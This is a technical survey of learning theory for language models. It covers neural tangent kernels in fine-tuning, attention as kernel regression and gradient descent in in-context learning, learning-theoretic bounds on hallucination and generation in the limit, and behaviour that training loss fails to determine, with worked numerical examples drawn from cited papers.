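| SST-2 | 0 | 2.519 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
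| SST-2 | 0.5 | 0.700 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.336 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.292 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A moderate penalty kept the weights much closer to their starting values with almost no loss of accuracy, but it did far less to make the model linear. On SST-2, a penalty of 10 reduced the distance the weights moved by 87% but reduced the difference from the linear model by only 17%, and penalties between 0.1 and 2 increased that difference. Small weight movements therefore don't suffice to show that a kernel describes the training.

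The kernel may still help predict fine-tuning accuracy with little compute. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both, from 32 examples per dataset. When they trained only the key matrices in three layers, datasets with lower condition numbers had higher accuracy. CoLA had a condition number of 2,320 and an accuracy of 73.3%, compared with 451 and 83.6% for SST-2, 39 and 88.2% for Yelp reviews, and 9.6 and 89.5% for IMDb. For Yelp, computing the kernel took about four minutes, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours.

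But four datasets are a small sample, and the theorem behind the forecast bounds only the training error. Within a single dataset, the condition number was little help in choosing which layers to train. On IMDb it was 179 for one choice of layers and 5,899 for another, yet the accuracies differed by less than 0.1 points.

*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) uses the same linear approximation to design a fine-tuning method. The evidence for the approximation comes mostly from experiments on classifying or scoring short texts with models of at most 1.3 billion weights. None of these experiments tested it on the long reinforcement-learning runs used to train current models to reason.

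### Why pretraining needs more than a fixed kernel

The kernel that works for fine-tuning is computed from gradients at the pretrained weights, so it already contains the features that pretraining produced. To explain those features in the same way, we would have to start from the kernel of a randomly initialized network, which contains no information about language.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, prove that such a kernel can need far more data than a trained network. Their inputs have $n$ coordinates. The first two are $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$ when the label is 1, and $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$ when it is $-1$. The rest are random signs that have nothing to do with the label. Four ReLU neurons are enough to compute the label:

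$$\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,-x_1)-\max(0,x_2)-\max(0,-x_2).$$

A two-layer network that minimizes its loss plus a small penalty on the size of its weights needs on the order of $n$ examples, while the NTK of the same architecture needs on the order of $n^2$, whatever coefficients the learner chooses. For $n=1{,}000$, ignoring constants, the network needs about a thousand examples and the NTK about a million.

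The label equals $x_1^2-x_2^2$, and there are about $n^2/2$ products of two coordinates. A randomly initialized network has no preferred direction, so its kernel cannot give extra weight to $x_1$ and $x_2$, whereas a network can learn to align its neurons' weights with these coordinates during training.

This theorem assumes that training finds the best weights. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent can find them in polynomially many steps if the network is infinitely wide. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, shows that a two-layer ReLU network trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent learns the XOR of two hidden bits from about $n$ examples, up to powers of $\log n$. At first the neurons are small and develop almost independently, and some of them pick out the hidden bits. Those neurons and their output weights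 then grow together until the neurons dominate the network.

Few such separations cover realistic networks. Telgarsky writes in *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory* that the XOR result fails with standard starting weights or with three or more hidden bits, and that no one knows how to prove a comparable gap for practical feed-forward networks or transformers. Experiments give good reason to think that transformers benefit from learning features, but no theorem shows how much data this saves them on language.

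Telgarsky nevertheless defends the NTK as a baseline for learning without new features. One can train a network and its linear approximation from the same starting weights on the same data, then measure how much better the network does. The fine-tuning results allow a rough version of this comparison. With 16 examples per label, ordinary fine-tuning beat the kernel by 0.7 percentage points on SST-2 and 24.3 on TREC, so TREC is the better place to look for features that fine-tuning had to change.

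## Attention as a kernel smoother, and learning from examples in the prompt

The neural tangent kernel describes how training changes a network's outputs. A language model can also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. A different kernel may describe in-context learning, because a softmax attention head computes a kind of kernel average every time it runs.

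### A softmax head as a weighted average

Nadaraya and Watson each proposed in 1964 to estimate an unknown label by averaging known ones, with more weight on examples that resemble the new input. For $N$ examples the estimate is

$$\hat y(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}K(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}K(x,x_i)}.$$

This method solves no equations, unlike the kernel regression of the previous section. For the earlier two-example problem, with labels 1 and $-1$ and similarities 0.7 and 0.4, it predicts $0.3/1.1=0.27$, while kernel regression predicts 0.6. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the method an early precursor of attention.

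If the value vectors hold the labels, a softmax attention head computes exactly this average. Its kernel compares the new input's query $q$ with an example's key $k$:

$$K(q,k)=\exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

Suppose a prompt contains three film reviews, each labeled 1 for positive or 0 for negative, followed by the unlabeled review "A delight from start to finish". Let $d_k=4$, so the attention head divides each dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}=2$.

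| Example | Label | $q\cdot k$ | Kernel value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A joy to watch" | 1 | 4 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| "Dull and far too long" | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |
| "The cast is superb" | 1 | 2 | 2.72 | 0.245 |

The output is $0.665+0.245=0.91$, so the head predicts a positive review. Doubling the dot products would put 87% of the weight on the first example, and setting them all to zero would give the plain average, 0.67. The scale of the query and key matrices therefore sets the bandwidth, which is how widely the weight is spread over the examples. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) shows that training one softmax attention unit on regression prompts amounts to learning this bandwidth. Attention without softmax cannot learn a bandwidth, because rescaling its weights changes every example's contribution by the same factor.

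When all keys have the same length, the head's kernel is equivalent to a Gaussian, $\exp(-\|q-k\|^2/2\sqrt{d_k})$, by an identity in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023). When their lengths differ, longer keys get extra weight. A classical smoother measures plain distance between inputs, whereas attention learns its measure of similarity from the labels, as *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out. The learned measure can be asymmetric because queries and keys come from different matrices.

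The NTK would compare the whole prompt with other prompts, treating its three reviews and the query as a single input. The attention kernel compares the query with the examples inside one prompt, and the model's weights stay fixed.

### Kernel regression in a pretrained model

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, argue that pretrained language models learn from prompts by this kind of averaging. Their theorem concerns an ideal predictor that knows how the pretraining text arose and applies Bayes' rule to the prompt. They model the text as a mixture of hidden Markov models, one for each task. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits one token from each. For an input string $x$, a matrix $T_x$ holds the probability of emitting $x$ on the way from each state to each other state. The kernel is

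$$K(x,x')=\mathrm{vec}(T_x)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{vec}(T_{x'}),$$

where $\mathrm{vec}$ lists a matrix's entries and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of those entries in pretraining text.

If $\Sigma$ matched the task exactly, the inverse covariance in the weights $K(x,x_i)$ would make the weighted average of the matrices $T_{x_i}$ over random examples equal $T_x$ on average. Label probabilities are linear in these matrices, so averaging the labels with the same weights would give the label probabilities for $x$. With $N$ examples, random variation adds an error of order $1/\sqrt N$. Using the covariance of pretraining text instead of the task's own adds another error, which does not shrink as the prompt gets longer.

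The theorem assumes that the examples are independent, that the separator between them always starts a fresh sample, and that the tasks differ enough for the prompt to identify the right one. It is not about transformers, and Han and colleagues connect it to attention by what they call a loose analogy, since their kernel is an inner product without the exponential. They argue for the analogy because exact inference would take about $2N$ matrix multiplications in sequence, too many for a fixed number of layers, while a kernel average needs only one attention layer once earlier layers have computed a vector for each example.

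They then used a sentiment task to look for such a layer in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters and 28 layers of 16 attention heads each. For each head, they took the largest attention weight within each example, used these weights to average the examples' labels, and compared the result with GPT-J's answer. The best head's result matched GPT-J's answer in 89.2% of cases and the true label in 86.4%.

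Picking the best of 448 heads inflates the agreement somewhat, but chance can't explain it, because if every head guessed at random on several hundred sentences, the best would agree with the model on fewer than 60%. The more serious problem is that a head can match the answer without causing it, for instance by attending to examples whose label earlier layers have already selected. One could test this by changing the head's attention and checking whether the answer changes. The match was also weaker elsewhere. Across six tasks, the head with the best average agreed with GPT-J in 62% to 82% of cases.

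One of Han and colleagues' results counts against the kernel explanation. On MNLI, an entailment task like SNLI, kernel regression on the features of one head was right on 97.4% of cases, while GPT-J was right on 38.3%. Two predictors with those accuracies can agree on at most 41% of cases, so this kernel regression cannot describe how GPT-J reached its answers. Han and colleagues nevertheless treat the regression's high accuracy as support for the explanation.

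The account does explain why prompts work better when their examples resemble the query. Suppose the true rule is $y=x^2$ and the query is $x=1$. Examples at 0 and 2 have an average label of 2, twice the correct answer, while examples at 0.9 and 1.1 have an average label of 1.01. Choosing similar examples reduces the bias, as a smaller bandwidth would. However, fitting a straight line to either pair gives the same prediction as averaging, so the benefit of similar examples does not show that the model is averaging.

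### Gradient descent on the prompt's examples

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, propose that attention layers train a small model on the examples in the prompt. Let the small model be $w\cdot x$, starting from $w=0$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on the squared error $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$ gives $w=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_ix_i$, so the prediction for a new input is

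$$\hat y(x)=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

An attention head without softmax can compute this sum, with $x$ as the query, $x_i$ as the keys and $y_i$ as the values. A stack of such layers can take one step per layer.

The two accounts can lead to different predictions. If the prompt maps 1 to 2 and 2 to 4, and the query is 3, the gradient step with $\eta=0.4$ gives $w=2$ and a prediction of 6. A Nadaraya–Watson average of the labels must lie between 2 and 4 for any kernel.

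Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random linear-regression prompts with ten examples each. It predicted almost the same values as one gradient step, even on inputs from a wider range than in training, where both did badly. After a correction for scale, averaging the trained weights with the hand-built ones left the loss unchanged, so training had found essentially the same solution. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at every step, though the match for a five-layer model required tuning ten additional parameters. The match was worse with softmax and layer normalization.

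For a single softmax layer, kernel smoothing and gradient descent can be the same computation. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) consider classification in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, where each label $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class. If a Gaussian kernel replaces the dot product, one gradient step of size $\eta$ from zero gives the class scores $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_iK(x,x_i)$. Setting $\eta=cN/\sum_iK(x,x_i)$ makes these scores $c$ times the Nadaraya–Watson average. A softmax head therefore takes one gradient step whose size falls when many examples lie near the query.

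Softmax layers trained on prompts with 100 examples in five classes came close to this formula. Most attended to similar examples and copied their labels. Others attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels, which an ordinary smoother does not do. Gradient descent with the same kernel but a fixed step size was about as accurate as the trained layers, but less confident in its answers, so its loss was higher. Dragutinović and colleagues leave models with several layers for future work.

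### From constructions to language models

A transformer can also perform Nadaraya–Watson regression exactly. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, build a five-layer transformer that does this for inputs with $D$ coordinates that lie on a curved surface of dimension $d$. The first four layers compute the squared distance from the query to each example, and a softmax head in the last layer averages the labels with Gaussian weights.

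Once the transformer has trained on enough different functions, the squared error falls as $N^{-2/(2+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors. This is the same rate as in Havrilla and Liao's scaling law. On a two-dimensional surface, quadrupling the number of examples therefore halves the error, even if each input has a thousand coordinates. But the theorem requires a lot of training. For 32 examples on an ordinary sphere, the transformer needs about 24 million training functions, ignoring constants and logarithms, before the error from limited training falls below the error from the short prompt.

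In an experiment on the sphere, they trained transformers on 50,000 functions and compared the last layer's attention with a Gaussian kernel. The average correlation fell from 0.86 with four examples in the prompt to 0.67 with 32. Part of this decline may come from the comparison itself, because a high correlation is easier to get with four points than with 32, and because the Gaussian's bandwidth was kept fixed although the best bandwidth shrinks as examples are added.

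Neither construction shows that a language model does the same thing. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some weights could carry out gradient descent from the claim that pretrained models do. The small models above were trained directly on regression prompts, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text.

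Their tests on LLaMA-7B showed several differences from gradient descent. Reordering eight news examples in the prompt clearly changed LLaMA's output probabilities, while gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order. So does Nadaraya–Watson averaging, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) replies that gradient descent depends on order if it takes the examples one at a time. But LLaMA was also more sensitive to order than stochastic gradient descent and Adam, a widely used variant, both of which can depend on order.

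The construction of von Oswald and colleagues fixes only the product of the key and query matrices, and dense matrices can have a sparse product. This weakens another objection, that the construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMA's key and query matrices zero, while the real matrices are much denser.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi also fine-tuned LLaMA on the same examples they had put in the prompt. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two orderings of the same prompt. This is good evidence that prompting does not imitate ordinary fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about whether the network trains a small model inside itself, because the fine-tuning ran for 200 passes and changed either all the weights or one layer's value matrix. An inner learner might update some other set of numbers, and in only a few steps.

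Random labels are a problem for both accounts. Han and colleagues note that language models can still do well when the labels in the prompt are random, although neither averaging such labels nor fitting a model to them gives useful predictions. The language model may instead recognize a familiar task from the examples and apply what it learned in pretraining.

### Tests that could separate the accounts

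After the first step, or from a starting point other than zero, each example's effect on gradient descent is proportional to its current prediction error, so surprising examples should have more influence. In a plain smoother, however, an example's weight depends only on its similarity to the query.

Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, tested this with pairs such as "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her". People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just read, and the effect is stronger when the verb usually takes the other structure. Language models showed the same pattern, which is evidence for learning from errors over plain smoothing. This result does not establish that the models use gradient descent, because a Bayesian learner also changes its predictions more after surprising evidence.

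Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) looked for the mechanism in a follow-up, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*. They averaged the internal activations of Llama models on example sentences and added the average to the activations for a new sentence presented without examples. From the middle layers onward, this shifted the model toward the structure in the examples. The added vectors also contained an error signal, but the model did not use it. The vectors alone did not reproduce the stronger effect of surprising examples, and the source of that effect is still unknown.

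Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 noisy points from a random function and asked for the value at a new point. With more points, the models' errors approached those of Gaussian-process regression, which is kernel regression with the correct kernel. Their errors were also well below those expected from copying the nearest example's label. This second comparison is a weak test, because with the reported variances of 0.001 for both the functions and the noise, always answering zero would do at least as well as copying the nearest label. The first comparison doesn't show which method the models use, because gradient descent with the same kernel can approach the same predictions.

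Akata and colleagues also found that the models' predictions fitted rough kernels better than smooth ones. However, their analysis also assigned a rough kernel to learners they had given a smooth one, because rough kernels allow a wider range of predictions.

A stricter approach is to require the model to average labels. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, did this with a transformer that classifies rows of a table from labeled rows in its input. They replaced its final prediction layer with an explicit kernel average of the labels and fine-tuned the model. On 55 datasets, it performed about as well as existing models of this type. So averaging labels can be enough when earlier layers supply good features. Language models, however, are not required to make predictions this way.

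Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, show that a model's predictions are weak evidence of its mechanism. Their learner was kernel regression with a fixed kernel that compares whole prompts, so it had no attention and learned no features. In one experiment, each prompt held seven input-output pairs from one of 16 linear rules, plus a new input. As the number of training prompts grew, the learner first learned the average rule, then approximately the rule that regression on the prompt would give, and finally the 16 training rules. Its error on new rules therefore fell and later rose.

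The middle stage needs only terms of degree three in the numbers in the prompt. The single gradient step of von Oswald and colleagues also has degree three, because each term multiplies a label, an example input and the query. So a learner can behave as if it were fitting a model to the prompt without having layers that carry out the fitting steps. In transformers, Turnbull and Simon substantially delayed the memorizing stage by making the distribution of training rules closer to a Gaussian, without changing the number of rules.

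## Hallucination: an error rate derived from learning theory

Language models sometimes generate plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses classical learning theory to derive a lower bound on how often this happens after pretraining. The bound depends mainly on a simple count in the training data and requires no knowledge of what the network computes internally.

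### From generating statements to classifying them

A finite set of plausible statements about people's birthdays consists of valid statements $\mathcal V$ and errors $\mathcal E$. We assume the training text contains only valid statements. A pretrained model generates statement $x$ with probability $\hat p(x)$, and its generation error, $\mathrm{err}_{\text{gen}}$, is the total probability it gives to errors.

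The same model can classify statements. We label $x$ valid if $\hat p(x)$ is greater than $1/|\mathcal E|$ and an error otherwise. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random. If $\mathrm{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share that this classifier mislabels, then

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{gen}}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{class}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\kappa.$$

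$\kappa$ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total probability of those statements in the training distribution.

The proof has two cases, one for each kind of mistake the classifier can make. Each erroneous statement the classifier accepts makes up $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ of the test data, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, more than twice as much. If the valid statements the classifier rejects have total probability $q$ in the training distribution, they make up $q/2$ of the test data. The model gives a total probability of at least $q-\kappa$ to statements below the threshold. Valid statements account for at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ of this, because each has probability at most $1/|\mathcal E|$, and the rest goes to errors.

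For example, suppose the text mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often and a model has learned 800 of them. The model states each known birthday with probability 1/1,000 and spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over all 365 dates for the other 200 people. Each of those 73,000 statements has probability 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects them all, including the 200 valid ones. It mislabels 20% of the valid half of the test data and none of the other half, so its error is 10%. The model gives the known birthdays the same total probability as the training distribution does, so $\kappa=0$. The lower bound is then 19.7%, and the model's generation error is 19.9%.

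### Facts without a pattern

Kalai and colleagues call a fact arbitrary if nothing else in the data helps to predict it. They model such facts by drawing the right answer to each prompt independently and uniformly at random. Birthdays are roughly of this kind, and the class of possible birthday assignments for $k$ people has VC dimension $k$. The class shatters the $k$ statements that each person was born on 1 January, because these can be true or false in any combination. It cannot shatter a larger set, because two of the statements would give the same person different birthdays and could not both be true. The number of examples needed in the worst case therefore grows in proportion to the number of people.

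The classifier does no better than chance on people absent from the training data. The model cannot depend on their birthdays, so we can treat the dates as drawn after training. If the classifier accepts a share $a$ of the dates for one person, it rejects the true date with probability $1-a$ and accepts a random wrong one with probability $a$. The average error is 50%. The factor of 2 in the inequality cancels this half, so the generation error is at least about the missing mass, the probability that a fresh statement concerns someone absent from the training data.

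Alan Turing devised an estimate of the missing mass, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It is the share of training examples that occur exactly once. To see why it works, remove one random statement about a birthday from the training data. That statement concerns someone absent from the rest exactly when the data mention the person only once. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, and leave answers such as "I don't know" out of the count. For birthdays they prove that, with 99% probability,

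$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{gen}}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln m}{\sqrt m}-\kappa.$$

Suppose 20 million out of 100 million training statements are about people who appear only once in the data, so the singleton rate is 20%. With $\kappa=0$, the model's error is then at least 18.0%. This bound is nearly the best possible, because a learner that memorizes the birthdays it has seen and guesses uniformly for everyone else has an error of at most 20.1%. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, the lower bound falls to 7.7%, and with fewer than about 330,000 it is below zero and rules nothing out.

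More data lowers the singleton rate, but only slowly if many facts are rare. If the $k$-th most common fact has frequency proportional to $k^{-1.5}$, the singleton rate falls as $m^{-1/3}$, and halving it takes eight times as much data. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) argues that text behaves this way, since larger training sets keep adding new rare items. Its measurements suggest that the rate declines more slowly for Wikipedia articles and stories than for programming problems.

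### Calibration and abstention

The bound is useful only if $\kappa$ is small, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. Kalai and colleagues multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a common factor, then rescale so that all probabilities sum to one. They show that $\kappa$ is the size of the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to this factor, measured at 1. If $\kappa$ is not zero, a small change in the factor would lower the loss, so training should already have made that change, provided the network can express it. Calibration in this sense is a weak requirement, since even a model that gives every statement the same probability has $\kappa=0$.

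A model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. Neither does one that states only the 800 birthdays it knows, but it gives them a total probability of 100% instead of 80%, which makes $\kappa$ 20% and brings the lower bound below zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the view that all language models must hallucinate. A program could avoid hallucinating by using a database of answers and a calculator, and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Their bound applies to base models, which have had only pretraining. They reproduce measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

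"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations survive later training because of the incentives that tests create. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines use this kind of scoring. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At $t=0.9$ the penalty is nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. The argument shows which answers such tests reward, but it does not measure how much of a model's guessing results from those tests.

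The derivation uses only the probabilities of whole statements, so it applies to any calibrated learner, even one without attention or next-token prediction, and cannot explain how transformers differ from other models. Architecture does affect another source of error in the same framework, which arises when no function in the model class separates valid statements from errors. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it cannot use an earlier pronoun to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "out of". If prompts about women and men are equally common, its error rate is at least 50%, however much data it has.

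### Tests with controlled training data

An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, assumed that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, separate its conclusion that a calibrated model must hallucinate from its conclusion that the hallucination rate is roughly the missing mass. Without the further assumption that all unseen facts have the same expected probability, the error term grows in proportion to the size of the training corpus, and the bound becomes vacuous for a large enough corpus.

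Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the earlier version by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained bigram models, which predict each token from the previous one, on 10,000 film records listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose as predicted, but only from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows this gap because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns treat the inequality as a guide and do not check it strictly.

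They found the same trend after fine-tuning two T5 and two GPT-2 models on invented biographies. They also deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some examples. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. In both GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10%. The theory does not predict this difference, because it allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less but does not imply that it will.

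*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the bigram experiment with 2,000 true statements among 25,000 possible ones. Repeating examples reduced hallucinations only modestly and unevenly. Adding the random noise used for privacy steadily increased them, because it moved probability from seen statements to unseen ones. The effect of miscalibration on hallucination therefore depends on which statements gain probability.

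The singleton rate also underestimates hallucination in privately trained models, because they may fail to learn facts they have seen many times. When Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts with the privacy parameter $\eta$ at 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. An automated checker marked 39.5% of the claims in science articles written by the private model VaultGemma as correct, compared with 50.4% for a non-private model of the same size. The checker's results often differed from human raters' judgments, but the raters also found more unsupported claims in text from a privately fine-tuned model.

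Some new statements are discoveries rather than hallucinations. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They suppose instead that the data make some unseen statements plausible, each with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true. The expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations among these plausible statements then lies between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$. If each has a 10% chance of being true, a model produces nine hallucinations for each discovery on average.

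They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B to propose chemical formulas and edits to DNA sequences, using training data with singleton rates from 0 to 100%. In both fields, the models exactly recovered a larger share of held-out answers as the singleton rate rose. For gpt-oss-20b on materials from the same source as the training data, hallucinations rose as well. Three or five passes through the final training set worsened calibration at high singleton rates, and discoveries no longer rose with the rate, as the theory predicts.

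This is indirect evidence for the original bound. In the chemistry experiments, a singleton was a combination of elements that appeared once, not an individual fact, so a model could learn patterns from the data that arbitrary facts lack. Uzunoglu and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation by fixing the number of combinations at 5,000 among 10,000 examples. But with that number fixed, raising the singleton rate also concentrated the other examples in fewer combinations. All these experiments set the singleton rate artificially in fairly small datasets, and none compared the rate in a large model's pretraining text with that model's hallucinations.

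### Generation in the limit

Another line of theory makes no assumptions about probabilities and studies whether a learner can eventually stop producing invalid output. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) models this as a game in which a language is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks a language from a known list $L_1,L_2,\dots$ and reveals its strings one at a time, so that every string in it eventually appears. After each one, the learner must produce a string from the same language that the adversary has not yet shown. The learner is never told whether its output is valid. It generates in the limit if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

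Generating valid strings can be much easier than identifying the language. Suppose each language is an arithmetic progression of integers, which may extend forever in one direction or both. After seeing 5 and 8, a learner can safely produce 11, because every progression that contains 5 and 8 and continues upwards also contains 11. But the learner can never be sure where the progression begins, or whether it has a beginning. Work by Gold and Angluin from 1967 to 1980 showed that identification is impossible for many simple collections of languages, including this one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation in the limit is possible for every countable collection.

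In their method, the learner generates from a critical language, which is one that fits the examples and is contained in every earlier language on the list that also fits. Containment matters because the first language that fits may be too large. If $L_1$ contains all integers and the true language $L_2$ contains only the even ones, the examples never rule out $L_1$, and a learner using it could keep producing odd numbers. At step $t$, the learner considers the first $t$ languages and generates from the last critical one. The examples eventually rule out every language before the true one that does not contain it. The true language then becomes critical and stays so. From then on, any critical language further down the list is a subset of the true language, so all its strings are valid.

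This result is consistent with the lower bound for calibrated models because the learner may generate from ever smaller parts of the true language, whereas a calibrated model must leave about as much probability for unseen facts as they have in the training distribution. According to Kalai and colleagues, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's work and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either hallucinate or miss part of the valid output. Arbitrary facts can also fall outside the theorem. For example, if there are infinitely many people, the possible assignments of birthdays form an uncountable collection.

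In *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, Li, Raman and Tewari (2024) compare generation with PAC and online learning and prove that neither generation nor learnability implies the other. They use a stricter standard for generation, under which some fixed number of distinct examples must be enough for every language in the class. One class that meets this standard but is not PAC learnable consists of all sets that contain every even number and finitely many odd ones. A learner can generate even numbers from the start, but the class shatters any finite set of odd numbers, so its VC dimension is infinite.

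A class can also be easy to learn online but impossible to generate from after a fixed number of examples. For each $d$, take a pair of infinite languages that share exactly $d$ strings, with no string in common between different pairs. An online learner makes at most two mistakes if it predicts 0 until its first mistake, which identifies the pair, since a second mistake identifies the language. But the $d$ shared strings don't determine which of the two languages a generator should continue, and because $d$ can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of examples is enough for the whole class. Li and colleagues capture this with the closure dimension, which is the size of the largest set of strings such that at least one language in the class contains the set, and all the languages containing it have only finitely many strings in common. Generation from a fixed number of examples is possible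 exactly when this dimension is finite. VC and Littlestone dimension therefore do not determine whether a class is easy to generate from.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let a learner make infinitely many mistakes but limit the long-run share of steps at which it makes them. A learner that errs only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 mistakes in the first million steps, but its long-run rate is zero. They prove that for some collections a learner can achieve rate zero but cannot make only finitely many mistakes. For every rate $\beta$ above zero and up to 1, there is a collection for which a learner can achieve $\beta$ but nothing lower. For another collection, the adversary can prevent any given learner from ever producing a valid new string.

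They find a similar hierarchy when the learner must also cover a given share of the language. For some collections, however, allowing a higher hallucination rate does not make greater coverage possible. All these results assume that the adversary reveals a new, valid string at every step, and they put no limit on the learner's computing power. The separations by hallucination rate also require uncountable collections. If every possible language has a finite description, such as a grammar or a computer program, the collection is countable, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem guarantees that some learner makes only finitely many mistakes.

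## Behaviour that training loss does not determine

The PAC, compression and hallucination bounds all concern averages over the training distribution. A prompt that makes up a ten-millionth of the training text counts for a ten-millionth of such an average, even if people later type it every day.

Suppose that one position in ten million comes right after a certain kind of question, and the next token there is "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. Model A gives exactly these probabilities. Model B swaps them, so its most likely answer to these questions is always the opposite of A's, and the two models agree everywhere else. B's expected loss is higher by $0.8\ln 9$, or 1.76 nats, at each such position, but averaged over all positions the difference is only $1.8\times10^{-7}$ nats, less than a ten-millionth of a typical loss of 2 nats. A test set of a million tokens has about a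 90% chance of containing no such question, in which case the two models have exactly the same test loss.

### The argument from non-identifiability

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* that this problem affects abilities people care about. They assume that large language models come close to the lowest possible loss on both training and test text. This is an idealization, since larger models still reach lower losses. The argument does not depend on it, because two models with the same higher loss can also differ as A and B do.

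The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a model's expected loss is above the minimum. It is an average over the training distribution, so a divergence of zero determines the model's predictions only after prompts that the distribution can produce. If some prompts have probability zero, many different models reach the minimum, and even unlimited data could not distinguish between them. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. If every prompt has some tiny probability, the minimum is unique, but models with a loss extremely close to it can still behave differently.

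The last premise is that useful abilities vary among these models. If they do, a bound on test loss cannot explain those abilities. Reizinger and colleagues support this premise with three case studies.

In one experiment on rule extrapolation, a transformer was trained on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, which obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a follows a b. The prompt abaa breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training, but a model can still satisfy the first rule by adding bb. The transformer completed 43.7% of such prompts with equal numbers of a's and b's. Two other models, trained with extra examples that encouraged or discouraged this behaviour, reached the same test loss but extrapolated at very different rates. Models with equal test loss can therefore differ in how often they extrapolate, although the extremes were produced with extra training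 data. The 43.7% is harder to interpret because the comparison was with an untrained network, which scored zero, and a model that had only learned to write some b's and stop would also match the numbers occasionally.

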